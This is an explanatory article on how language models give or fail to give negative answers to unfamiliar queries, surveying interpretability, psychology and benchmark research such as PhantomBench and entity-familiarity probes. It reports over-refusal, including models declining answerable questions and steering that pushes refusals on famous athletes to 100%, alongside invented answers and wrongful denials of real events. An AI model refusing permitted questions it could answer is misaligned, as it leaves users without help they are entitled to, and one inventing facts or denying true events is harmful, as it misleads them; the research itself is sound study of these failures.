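# Testing whether language models can give appropriate negative answers to unfamiliar queries

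## What counts as an appropriate negative answer

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. It acquires this ability, along with a great deal of factual information, by training on trillions of words. Some of the factual questions people ask it are unfamiliar queries, which concern things the model has learned little or nothing about, such as a firm too small for anyone to have written about, an event from last week, or a garbled medical term. The right response is a negative answer, meaning any reply that declines to supply the requested content ("I don't know", "I have no record of that", "that does not exist"). Models often invent an answer instead, and researchers have built tests to measure how often they do so and whether they decline the right questions.

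The wording of a negative answer matters because "I don't know" is a claim about the model's ability to answer the question, whereas "That does not exist" is a much stronger claim about the world. Whether a model has grounds for either answer depends on how it stores facts.

### How a model holds facts

During training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next tokens become slightly more probable. The model then retains only this small change in its weights, not the passage itself.

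*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes parametric memory, which training stores in the model's weights, from contextual memory, the text in the current prompt, and external memory, the documents that a search engine or database supplies. A system with external memory can run a search, get no results and report that. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the instructions placed before conversations in its chat products, require Claude Opus 4.7 to search its list of tools before it replies that it lacks access to something. Parametric memory offers no comparable lookup on which to base a negative answer.

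To see why, it helps to look at the storage itself. Research on the inner workings of models locates factual knowledge largely in components called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which behave roughly like tables of keys and values. A key is a vector that stands for something like "capital of France", and its value is a vector that stands for "Paris". Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, make this precise. An MLP $g$ stores a set of facts if, for every key $k_i$, its output matches the right value $v_{f(i)}$ better than any other value $v_j$:

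$$\langle g(k_i), v_{f(i)} \rangle > \langle g(k_i), v_j \rangle \quad \text{for all } j \neq f(i)$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, here a measure of similarity. The definition has no equivalent of an empty slot. An MLP given a key it never stored still returns a vector, and some value will normally match that vector best. In the simplest memories of this type, the output is a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the query, so an unfamiliar name returns a blend of the values stored for similar names. Other parts of the network may detect that the match was poor, but they have to learn to do so.

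Storing a fact also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Garcia and colleagues put a fact-storing MLP into a small Transformer block (the building block of current language models), buried each key among junk tokens and checked whether the block returned the right value. The MLP counted as storing all the facts once the smallest gap between a right value and its closest competitor rose above zero. The block's accuracy lagged until that gap was clearly larger, because the attention layers, which gather information from the surrounding text, pass the MLP a noisy version of the key. The block is a laboratory construction far smaller than a commercial model, but it illustrates how a network can hold a fact and still fail to retrieve it.

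The other constraint is storage capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on random strings and real text, and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They also mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the estimate holds at that size (their own models stopped at 1.5 billion parameters), that model can store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens, which is far too little for a full copy of its training text. They also found that as the training data grow beyond a model's capacity, the model keeps less about individual samples and more of the patterns that many samples share.

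Ordinary training also doesn't attach a source to the knowledge a model retains. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe models as "often oblivious" to where their knowledge came from, and trace this to standard training, which neglects attribution. To teach a model to name its source, they had to insert an identifier into every document, using fictitious biographies, and then train the model to cite it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, extended the idea to real documents, but had to generate large amounts of additional training text that tied facts to document titles in both directions. They cite earlier studies in which 86% and up to 91.4% of the references that models produced unaided were hallucinated.

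A model has no log of what it encountered in training, so the reply "I have never encountered this" is an inference, perhaps from a weak match, the look of the name, or just a habit of phrasing. A model's claim that it has encountered something has the same weakness. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum, so a correct answer does not prove that the answer was in the training data.

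### Five situations behind a question

When a model must answer a user's question from its weights alone, the question could have arisen from any of five different situations. The common negative answers are true in only some of them.

| Situation | A fitting reply | "I don't know" | "I have no record of it" | "I have never encountered it" | "It does not exist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existence: there is no such thing, and nobody has written about it | "I know of nothing by that name, and it may well not exist"; a flat denial if there are good grounds | true | true | true | true |
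| No exposure: the thing is real, but no training text mentioned it | "I have no record of that, though it may exist" | true | true | true | false |
| No trace: training text mentioned it but left nothing usable in the weights | "I have no reliable information on that" | true | true | false | false |
| Recall failure: the model encodes the fact, but the question does not bring it out | "I can't recall that; a clue or another wording might help" | true | false | false | false |
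| Recall: the question brings the fact out | the answer itself | false | false | false | false |

A model "encodes" a fact here if it reproduces the fact in at least one favourable context. Non-existence, no exposure and no trace all count as genuine absence, since the weights hold no usable version of the fact. The row for non-existence leaves out things like unicorns, because people have written a great deal about them and a model can learn that they do not exist.

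"I don't know" is true in four of the five situations, which makes it the safe answer but also the least informative. "It does not exist" is right in only one, and non-existence and no exposure can look identical from inside the model because the training text mentions the thing in neither case. Even a model with perfect insight into its own weights would have to assume that it would have learned about the thing if it were real before it could deny that the thing exists. That assumption is excellent for a European capital or a planet of the solar system but useless for a village choir.

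The premise fails altogether for anything after the training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the training data. In its instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic puts the model's reliable cutoff at the end of January 2026, tells it that it "often can't know either way" about later events, and directs it to neither agree with nor deny claims about them when it cannot search the web.

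### An invented term and a forgotten gig

Jung and Gonen (2026) invented the term "entermolecule chemistry" for *PhantomBench*, a benchmark of invented terms and names, by splicing *enteric* and *macromolecule* and substituting the result for *nuclear* in *nuclear chemistry*. They kept a term only if a search of a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens found no exact match, so this one almost certainly belongs under non-existence. If so, all four sentences in the table are true of it. A good reply would be that the model knows of no such field and that the name looks like a blend of two others. A reply that defines it as the study of large molecules in the gut would sound sensible, but the definition would be made up.

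Jung and Gonen acknowledge that a term missing from their corpus may still exist, and that the corpus stops in 2023. If a chemist has coined "entermolecule chemistry" since then, a question about it now belongs in the "no exposure" category. "I don't know" would still be a true answer, but "it does not exist" would be false.

Some questions ask about real but obscure facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), which introduced the WikiProfile benchmark, gives the example of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis, so a reply that no famous band started there would be false whether or not the model remembers the fact.

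The other four situations are all possible. If the model's training text never covered the band's early days, it has had no exposure, and "I have no record of that" is correct. If a page or two mentioned the gig but the model did not retain the detail, "I have no record of that" is still correct, but "I have never encountered it" no longer is. In a recall failure, the model has a record but cannot retrieve it from the question asked. For example, it may complete a sentence about where Oasis first played with the name of the club, yet fail to name the band when given the club. The accurate reply is then that it cannot recall the name. Finally, if the model can produce "Oasis" in response to the question, it should give that answer.

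*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reviews several lines of earlier work in which models held more facts than they produced, with recall that favoured popular facts and often worked in only one direction of a relation. Calderon and colleagues call facts the model lacks "empty shelves" and facts it holds but fails to recall "lost keys". Missing facts call for more training data or a larger model, while the model may recall a fact it already holds if the user rewords the question or if it generates some text about the problem before answering, which researchers call thinking. A user who is told only "I don't know" about the Boardwalk cannot tell which remedy to try.

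### Four names for what the model does

Abstention means declining to answer, whatever reason the model gives. The term describes observable behaviour and doesn't imply that the model was right or wrong to decline. Over-refusal is abstention on a question the model would have answered correctly, such as replying "I don't know" when it could have replied "Oasis". To identify over-refusal, a tester has to find out what the model would have answered, for instance by asking again in a way that forces a guess.

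Hallucination has no settled definition. For unfamiliar queries, it usually means an invented answer, and Jung and Gonen can apply this definition very strictly because any information about a non-existent thing must be made up. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose reserving the word for confident errors, whereas the traditional view counts every factual error. If a model answers the Boardwalk question with the wrong band but adds that it is only guessing, the answer is a hallucination on the traditional view but a hypothesis on theirs. Hallucination rates depend on both the definition and the set of questions, so they are not comparable between tests that differ in either.

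Wrongful denial means telling the user that something real does not exist or did not happen. It is the most awkward of the four to classify because the reply both withholds the requested content, which makes it an abstention, and asserts something false. A grader who records only whether the model answered or declined will credit the model for caution.

Deployed models also wrongly deny true statements. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses a sentence in the instructions for Claude 4.6 which stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. According to Willison, the model would otherwise have denied this because its knowledge stopped too early and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, so the true statement resembled a known falsehood.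 A later case concerns Anthropic itself, which suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 and restored it on July 1. The instructions for Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quotes, describe the episode and direct the model to confirm it when asked, so that it "doesn't deny the suspension happened". In both cases Anthropic corrected a single fact by writing it into the prompt, which works only for denials that somebody has foreseen.

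### Why the ability is hard to measure

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models are well calibrated when they evaluate their own answers in a suitable format, and that training can teach a model to predict whether it knows an answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) both cite this as early evidence of self-knowledge. Zhangyue Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions that *KnowRL* (2025) still used as a standard benchmark. Later studies disagree. A survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), *Metacognition in LLMs*, lists some that find no awareness of knowledge limits and others that find some, often less than in humans.

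One difficulty is that testers rarely know what a model has learned, because most cannot inspect its training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of the documentation for 41 models from 17 families, points out that access to a model's weights does not give access to its data. It adds that naming a source such as Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, does not reveal which pages a developer used or how they were processed. Testers can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in the training data, a technique called membership inference. According to Zhang and colleagues, conventional versions of it often do little better than guessing under standard training conditions, and Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have trained on too much data for it to work reliably on an average text.

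Even whether a text counts as part of the training data can be unclear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that a text from outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, while a paraphrase of a training text can preserve its information without matching a single full sentence. A tester with the complete training data would know what the model was exposed to, but not whether it encoded a given fact or can recall that fact when asked a particular question. Calderon and colleagues note that an accuracy score alone cannot separate a fact the model never encoded from one it cannot recall, because both lead to the same wrong answer. Either can also lead the model to answer "I don't know".

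A tester must then work out what a negative answer means. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions they collected into several types. In some, the model expresses uncertainty or asks for more context. In others, it assumes a typing error and discusses a similar term, or guesses what the unfamiliar name means from its parts. In the most deceptive type, the model declines to give a detail about something but assumes that the thing exists. For example, a model asked when the imaginary science of entermolecule chemistry began might reply that the field has no clear date of origin. Instructions also make negative answers harder to interpret. If the developer has told the model to say it doesn't know about anything after a certain date, a correct "I can't know" about a recent event may show that the model followed the prompt and reveal little about how well it can identify what it has learned.

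Finally, a tester has to distinguish recognizing an unfamiliar term from a general habit of refusing. Yona and colleagues observe that a model can reach zero hallucinations by declining whenever it is not certain, but that such a model is practically useless. On a test with 100 questions about invented terms and 100 about real ones that the model could answer, a model that declines all 200 gets a perfect score on the invented half. A model that declines 80 of the questions about invented terms and 10 of those about real ones scores lower on that half, but only its refusals help indicate whether a term is invented.

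Good calibration is not enough to show that a model's negative answers are appropriate, because its stated confidence can match its average rate of correct answers without identifying which questions it will get wrong. A rising score on factual questions is not enough either. Yona and colleagues argue that gains in factual accuracy have come mostly from models encoding more facts, and much less from models better recognizing where their knowledge stops. The habit of refusing appears in Jung and Gonen's results, where Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had the highest abstention rates on invented terms and names but also tended to abstain more often on common, real ones.

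## How people and models could tell that something is unfamiliar

To decline the right questions, a model needs some signal that separates what it has learned from what it hasn't. It could get one in two ways. In a failed search, the person or model looks for an answer, finds nothing good enough and gives up. With a fast unfamiliarity signal, the person or model registers that the question concerns something new and declines without searching. Psychologists have studied both in people for decades, and the mistakes people make are a fair guide to the mistakes to look for in models.

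### Quick "don't know" answers in people

People can often say "I don't know" very quickly. Someone who has never followed baseball can tell immediately, without running through any names, that they wouldn't recognize the name of the New York Yankees' second baseman in 1962. This speed suggests that people have some way of detecting their ignorance other than searching their memory. Otherwise "I don't know" would be among their slowest answers, since they would have to finish the search first.

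Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey tried to explain this speed in *Decisions about ignorance* (1981). Their participants memorized statements, including explicit statements that a particular thing was unknown. They later took longer to answer "don't know" about those things than about things the statements had never mentioned. Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed that people first check memory for anything relevant. If they find nothing, they can answer "don't know" at once. If they find something, they have to examine it, which takes time even when it is a statement that the answer is unknown.

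*Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997) extended this work to stories. In some conditions, readers said "don't know" faster when a story had given no information about the answer than when it had stated that nobody knew. Their speed was related to how familiar the question was, which suggests that people begin by checking the question itself. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) had drawn a similar conclusion from a word-finding study, in which they gave 56 people 62 definitions and sorted each response into one of nine memory states. They inferred that retrieval starts with a cursory check of whether the definition's word is likely to be available.

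Judgments like these belong to what psychologists call the feeling of knowing, a person's sense that they have an answer in memory even though they can't currently produce it. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that this feeling develops in stages. The familiarity of the question influences it first. If the question is familiar enough to prompt a memory search, any fragments of an answer that come to mind influence it later.

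### Familiar questions with unknown answers

Judging by the question can mislead, because a question can be familiar when its answer is not. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter showed this with arithmetic in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992). Participants saw a series of problems, some of them repeatedly, and had less than a second to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it. When a problem reused familiar numbers but changed the operation, participants tended to choose retrieval, although they had never worked out that answer. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing does not come simply from starting to retrieve the answer.

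Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, separated familiarity with the cue from recall of the answer more directly, using pairs of words. Some participants produced the second word of a pair from a hint while others read it. Producing the word improved recall without changing the feeling of knowing. Rating the first word for pleasantness beforehand strengthened the feeling but did not affect recall. The separation was less clear for general-knowledge questions, where prior exposure to the answer also strengthened the feeling. Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016), in *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, found that people also gave higher ratings in a familiar setting. According to Koriat (1993), the standard finding is that the feeling still predicts memory performance better than chance, but far from perfectly.

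People who fail to retrieve an answer can also say either "I don't remember" or "I don't know", which Coane and Umanath (2019) studied as distinct experiences of retrieval failure in *I don't remember vs. I don't know*. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* describes not remembering as the feeling of having met the information before but being unable to retrieve it. People may not tell the two kinds of failure apart accurately. In the same study, participants who took a difficult general-knowledge test lowered their ratings of their memory as well as their knowledge, possibly because they blamed some failures on memory when they had never learned the answers. Models also produce both phrases, but they have even less basis for choosing between them because they have no log of their training.

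People also infer that something is false because they haven't heard of it. Dedre Gentner and Allan Collins examined this inference in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (1981). People reason, "I would have known it if it were true", and a model needs the same assumption before it can deny that something exists. The inference is stronger when the event would have been important and when the person knows the subject well. It misleads people who overestimate how much of a subject they know, or who haven't noticed that their information is out of date. Claude's mistaken denials about the American presidency came from outdated information. Familiarity with a subject can make the error worse, because it also makes people more confident that they would have heard.

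### How a model marks a name as unknown

A person can stop searching early, but a standard language model runs every token through the same stack of layers whether or not the question is familiar. Speed therefore can't distinguish a fast unfamiliarity signal from a failed search in a model, but the point at which the evidence appears can. A fast signal would be a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads, and would be present before the model produced any of its answer. A failed search would show up in the answer, for instance if the model gave a different name each time someone repeated the question.

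Researchers look for such patterns with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations by adding a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called latents, respond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a sentiment.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this tool to Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. They tested the models on attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded everything in between. For each latent $j$ they then computed a separation score:

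$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the fraction of names in each group for which the latent is active on the last token. A latent would score 1 if it were active on every unknown name and no known one. A latent could also score well by detecting some quirk of basketball players' names, so Ferrando and colleagues compared each latent's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the latent with the highest. They found a latent for known names in the same way.

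The latents that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the known-entity latent activates on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity latent activates on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The unknown-entity latents were more active on these titles, and the known-entity latents were less active.

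A latent that merely accompanies unfamiliar names might have no influence on what the model does. The usual test is steering, which adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the latent's direction $d_j$ to the activations $x$ while the model works:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the chat version of the small Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, many of which it would otherwise have answered. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent led the model to invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly across the whole set of unknown entities. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more, which is better evidence that the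 model relies on that direction when it declines.

The latents came from the base model, before its developers had trained it to converse or to decline questions, so that training seems to have reused an existing signal. The signal also affects the search for an answer. Some attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that move information between tokens, normally retrieve facts about an entity from its name. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made those heads attend less to the name. This resembles Koriat and Levy-Sadot's account of people, in which low familiarity keeps the search from starting.

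One reason for caution is that the steering vectors were about twice the size of the activations, so the experiments show what the direction can do under strong steering. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model may guess an attribute correctly without knowing the entity, or know the entity but fail to recall the attributes they asked for. Their "unknown" group may therefore contain some recall failures.

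Asking the model outright works less well. When Ferrando and colleagues asked it "Are you sure you know" a player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for entities in the unknown group, and steering shifted this answer only slightly. A tester who relied on the question alone would have missed the signal in the activations.

### Declining by default

In 2025 Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which replaces a model's MLPs with more interpretable components and then tracks how features (which play much the same role as latents) activate or suppress one another.

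The model declines to answer by default, because a group of "can't answer" features becomes active for practically any prompt in the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant. When a prompt contains a name, a second group of features, which respond to unfamiliar names, also promotes declining. This second group also seems to be on by default. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups, allowing the model to answer.

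Anthropic's main examples are Michael Jordan and the invented Michael Batkin. When the user asked which sport Jordan plays, features for Jordan triggered the known-answer features and the model replied "basketball". For Batkin, nothing switched off the default, and the model apologized that it had no definitive record of him. Without the conversational format, the same model continued a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball", because such a sentence normally ends in a sport. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the assistant also named a more or less random sport.

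This design fails when a name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan example were weakly active, apparently because Karpathy's name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher. The model seems to have made the same mistake as Reder and Ritter's participants, who took familiar numbers as a sign that they knew the answer.

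This account of the circuit is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than natural activations. The substitute components also only approximate the original ones. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives some independent support from another model. It found shared entity features across layers 4 to 10, where Ferrando and colleagues had reported a peak at layer 9. In Arabic, this model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on that wrong answer, so these features don't track whether the stored answer is true.

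### Measuring familiarity with probes

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work, even for a handful of prompts. It takes less work to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to predict something about a question, such as whether the name in it is familiar. Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC, which here is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen familiar name as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

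*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka gave the model a question of the form "Who is this? Answer in one sentence" and recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it began to answer.

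As well as a probe, Brzezinka tried two measures that need no training. They rest on the idea that recalling a fact might concentrate activity in a few neurons, while making something up might spread it out. One of them, the inverse participation ratio (IPR), starts from the share $p_i$ of the total activity that each neuron contributes:

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

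Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. The IPR is 1 if one neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.001 if a thousand neurons share it equally.

In every model and category, the better of the two untrained measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95, and the probe reached at least 0.99. Brzezinka picked the best-performing layer each time, so some of this could have been luck. For the athletes, though, the untrained measures still averaged 0.93 to 0.97 when the layer was chosen on one half of the names and tested on the other. The odd look of invented names can't explain the result either, because famous athletes were just as easy to separate from obscure real ones.

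All four models had a nearly perfect familiarity signal, but they often failed to describe famous athletes correctly. From the smallest model to the largest, they described 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, according to a strict grader. That grader penalized some answers only because a length limit had cut them short. Under a more lenient grader, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models often identified the athlete correctly and then added invented championships. The four models almost never declined to answer. An audit of 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes found two refusals and one hedged reply.

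*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) followed this up with twelve models from four families and 1,440 names. The 1,200 real names ranged from obscure to famous, as measured by Wikipedia page views. In the two families adapted to Polish, Bielik and PLLuM, the familiarity score rose with page views, with average correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, the correlation was never above 0.11, although these models could still distinguish real names from invented ones. The difference came from further training on Polish text, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair of models with the same architecture and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. The score therefore appears to reflect how much text about these people and places was in a model's training data, as well as whether the name appeared there at all.

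The follow-up also repeated the steering experiment on Gemma-4-12B with athletes. Without steering, the model declined 24% of questions about famous athletes and 73% of those about obscure or invented ones. Pushing its activations in the "unfamiliar" direction raised the refusal rate for famous athletes to 100%. Pushing them in the "familiar" direction lowered the rate for obscure or invented athletes to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Random directions of equal size produced nonsense and never a refusal, so the result doesn't come from simply disturbing the activations. However, Brzezinka derived the direction from the same athletes used in the test and applied it throughout the answer. The experiment shows that a familiarity direction can control refusals, but not that it ordinarily determines when Gemma refuses.

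Gemma-4 was the only family that declined at all. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models each gave 1,600 answers on the new set of names without a single refusal. Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for real cities. Brzezinka attributes this gap to a policy of caution about biographies. Even a model with a working signal may therefore apply it to some kinds of question and not to others, so a test using only invented people would overstate how well such a model handles invented places.

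### From an unfamiliar name to an unknown fact

Most of this evidence is about whether a name is familiar, but the user wants a fact. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined how far familiarity with a name indicates knowledge of the fact. They had LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as one about Barack Obama's city of birth. For every wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant the wrong answer depended on something the model had associated with the name. One example is "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, since he lived and worked there for years and the two names often appear together. A small change meant the name had contributed little and the model was in effect guessing.

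Cheang and colleagues also grouped the subjects by Wikipedia page views, which gives a rough test of whether a familiar name means the model knows facts about the subject. LLaMA answered only 5% of the questions about the least popular subjects correctly, so declining all of them would have been right 95% of the time. It answered 52% correctly for the most popular subjects, so treating a familiar name as a sign that the model can answer would have been right only about half the time. Page views are a stand-in for what the model has read, and the exact percentages depend on which facts the questions covered, but an unfamiliar name is much stronger evidence that the model lacks a fact than a familiar name is that it has one.

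A model can sometimes answer a query that contains an unfamiliar name. The string "Michael Joordan" is unfamiliar and activates the unknown-entity latent, but the user almost certainly means Michael Jordan. A model may also be able to guess an attribute, such as nationality, from the form of a name. And a question can ask about a familiar subject through an unfamiliar detail. "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" mentions the club, which few people have written about, but not Oasis, about whom the model has probably read a great deal. A low familiarity score for the club would lead the model to decline a question that it might have answered with a better clue.

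The errors that depend on a familiar subject are also the hardest to detect. Detectors that use LLaMA's internal states scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on wrong answers that did not draw on the subject, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on those that did. When Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline, it declined 82% of the questions that had led to guesses, but only 33% of those that had led to errors like "Chicago". They argue that the internal states reflect whether the model is recalling something, and that recalling a misleading association looks much the same as recalling the right fact.

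In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other factual datasets and predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence, but they did poorly on mathematics. Trivia datasets usually mix famous subjects with obscure ones, so some of the probes' success could come from measuring familiarity. When Brzezinka controlled for this by testing only famous athletes, the results were erratic. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 in the comparisons with enough right and wrong answers to be meaningful, and even the highest figure is only suggestive because the test included just 42 athletes. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate latent in a Gemma chat model that predicted wrong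 answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this latent responds to passages about undisclosed information or a fire whose cause is still under investigation, so it may represent something closer to "unknown" in general than to an unfamiliar name.

Semantic entropy is a measure of the other route, failed search. It groups several answers to the same question by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. In Brzezinka's larger set of names, it was poor at telling real names from invented ones, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.75, against 0.86 to 0.93 for the probe. This makes sense because a model's answers about an obscure real person can be as inconsistent as its answers about an invented one. The two methods were about equally good at predicting which real names the model would get wrong in the three models that never decline (0.78 to 0.81 for semantic entropy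 and 0.72 to 0.91 for the probe), though two of those models gave so few correct answers that small differences mean little. A tester who wants to know whether a model recognizes an invented name can therefore learn more from the model's state before it answers. For doubtful facts about real people, comparing repeated answers is about as informative and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

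Both kinds of measurement become harder when the model generates thinking before its answer, because its state at the end of the question precedes that thinking. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe, the simplest kind, reached an AUROC of only 0.64 when predicting the success of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting. A more flexible probe reached 0.76. But when predicting how often the model would succeed, the flexible probe deteriorated even more than the linear one, so part of the information may have become less accessible.

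*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tracks uncertainty throughout a model's reasoning. It derives directions in the model's activations from words that express doubt and certainty, and sorts the doubt into ambiguity, conflicting evidence, missing information and a general category. The resulting score, which also uses the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, outperformed established methods across three reasoning models and four benchmarks. A measure of missing information would suit a test of unfamiliar queries, but the benchmarks tested reasoning, so we don't yet know whether the measure would respond to an invented name.

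Internal measurements are useful to test designers mainly because they can explain why a model fails to give a negative answer. When a Bielik model invents a career for a non-existent athlete, its activations show that it can detect that the athlete is unfamiliar, even though its answer suggests otherwise. The fix is therefore to change how the model uses that signal. If the signal were absent, training the model to decline more often would mostly teach it to decline indiscriminately.

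High scores on invented names still need checking against simpler explanations. A classifier that used only the letters in Brzezinka's names, without a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.79, so much of the probe's 0.86 to 0.93 could come from how invented names look. In the earlier study, a signal that measured only familiarity should have been unable to tell obscure real athletes from invented ones, since the models had learned almost nothing about either group. The untrained measures separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. Brzezinka treats this as an upper limit on how much the names' form and plausibility contribute, and allows that the models may have had some slight familiarity with the real names. The separation is still far weaker than the one between famous and obscure athletes. A signal like this can support the answer "I have no record of that person" but is a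 poor basis for saying that the person does not exist.

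## Test questions about things the model cannot have learned

To test negative answers, a researcher needs questions that a model cannot answer from memory, and needs to be sure of this without seeing the training data. The researcher can invent something and ask about it, or ask about a real event from after the training cutoff. The two methods catch different mistakes. "That does not exist" is a correct reply to a question about an invented disease, so a test that uses only inventions can't catch a model that denies things too readily. Questions about real events after the cutoff can, because the same reply would be wrong.

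### How PhantomBench makes its inventions

Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench, the source of "entermolecule chemistry", from lists of real terms in medicine, science and law, and real names of events, places and creative works. They made the other terms in much the same way, replacing half the words of a real term with blends or with words from other terms. This produced "levamisole dermatitis", "reversion nullius" and "Convulorrhea". For names, they found fragments that recur in many real ones, such as "Methods in" among conferences, and attached rarer fragments to them. The results include a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human" and the "Dock Hill miners' strike".

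They used Infini-gram to search their corpus, Dolma, for exact matches. Dolma includes web pages, academic papers, books, code and encyclopedias. Infini-gram is case-sensitive, so they tried four capitalizations of each candidate and discarded the candidate if any version appeared. That left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names.

Each invented thing appears in four basic types of question: whether it exists, what it means, when it emerged or took place, and where. Only the first type leaves open the possibility that it doesn't exist.

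The models answered in their own words, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer was an abstention. Its instructions told it to accept an expression of doubt, an admission of ignorance, an objection to the question, a request for context or an answer to a revised question. The hallucination rate (HR) is the share of the $N$ answers $r_i$ that the judge did not accept as abstentions:

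$$\text{HR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i \text{ is not an abstention}]$$

On a sample of 120 answers, the judge agreed with four human raters about as well as they agreed with one another.

### How models responded

Six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the full set. On average, they treated the invented term as real in 16.2% of existence questions and 33.4% of meaning questions. A model may therefore tell one user that a term doesn't exist but define it for another who asks what it means. Averaging Jung and Gonen's results in the same way gives 22.0% for dates and 28.7% for places.

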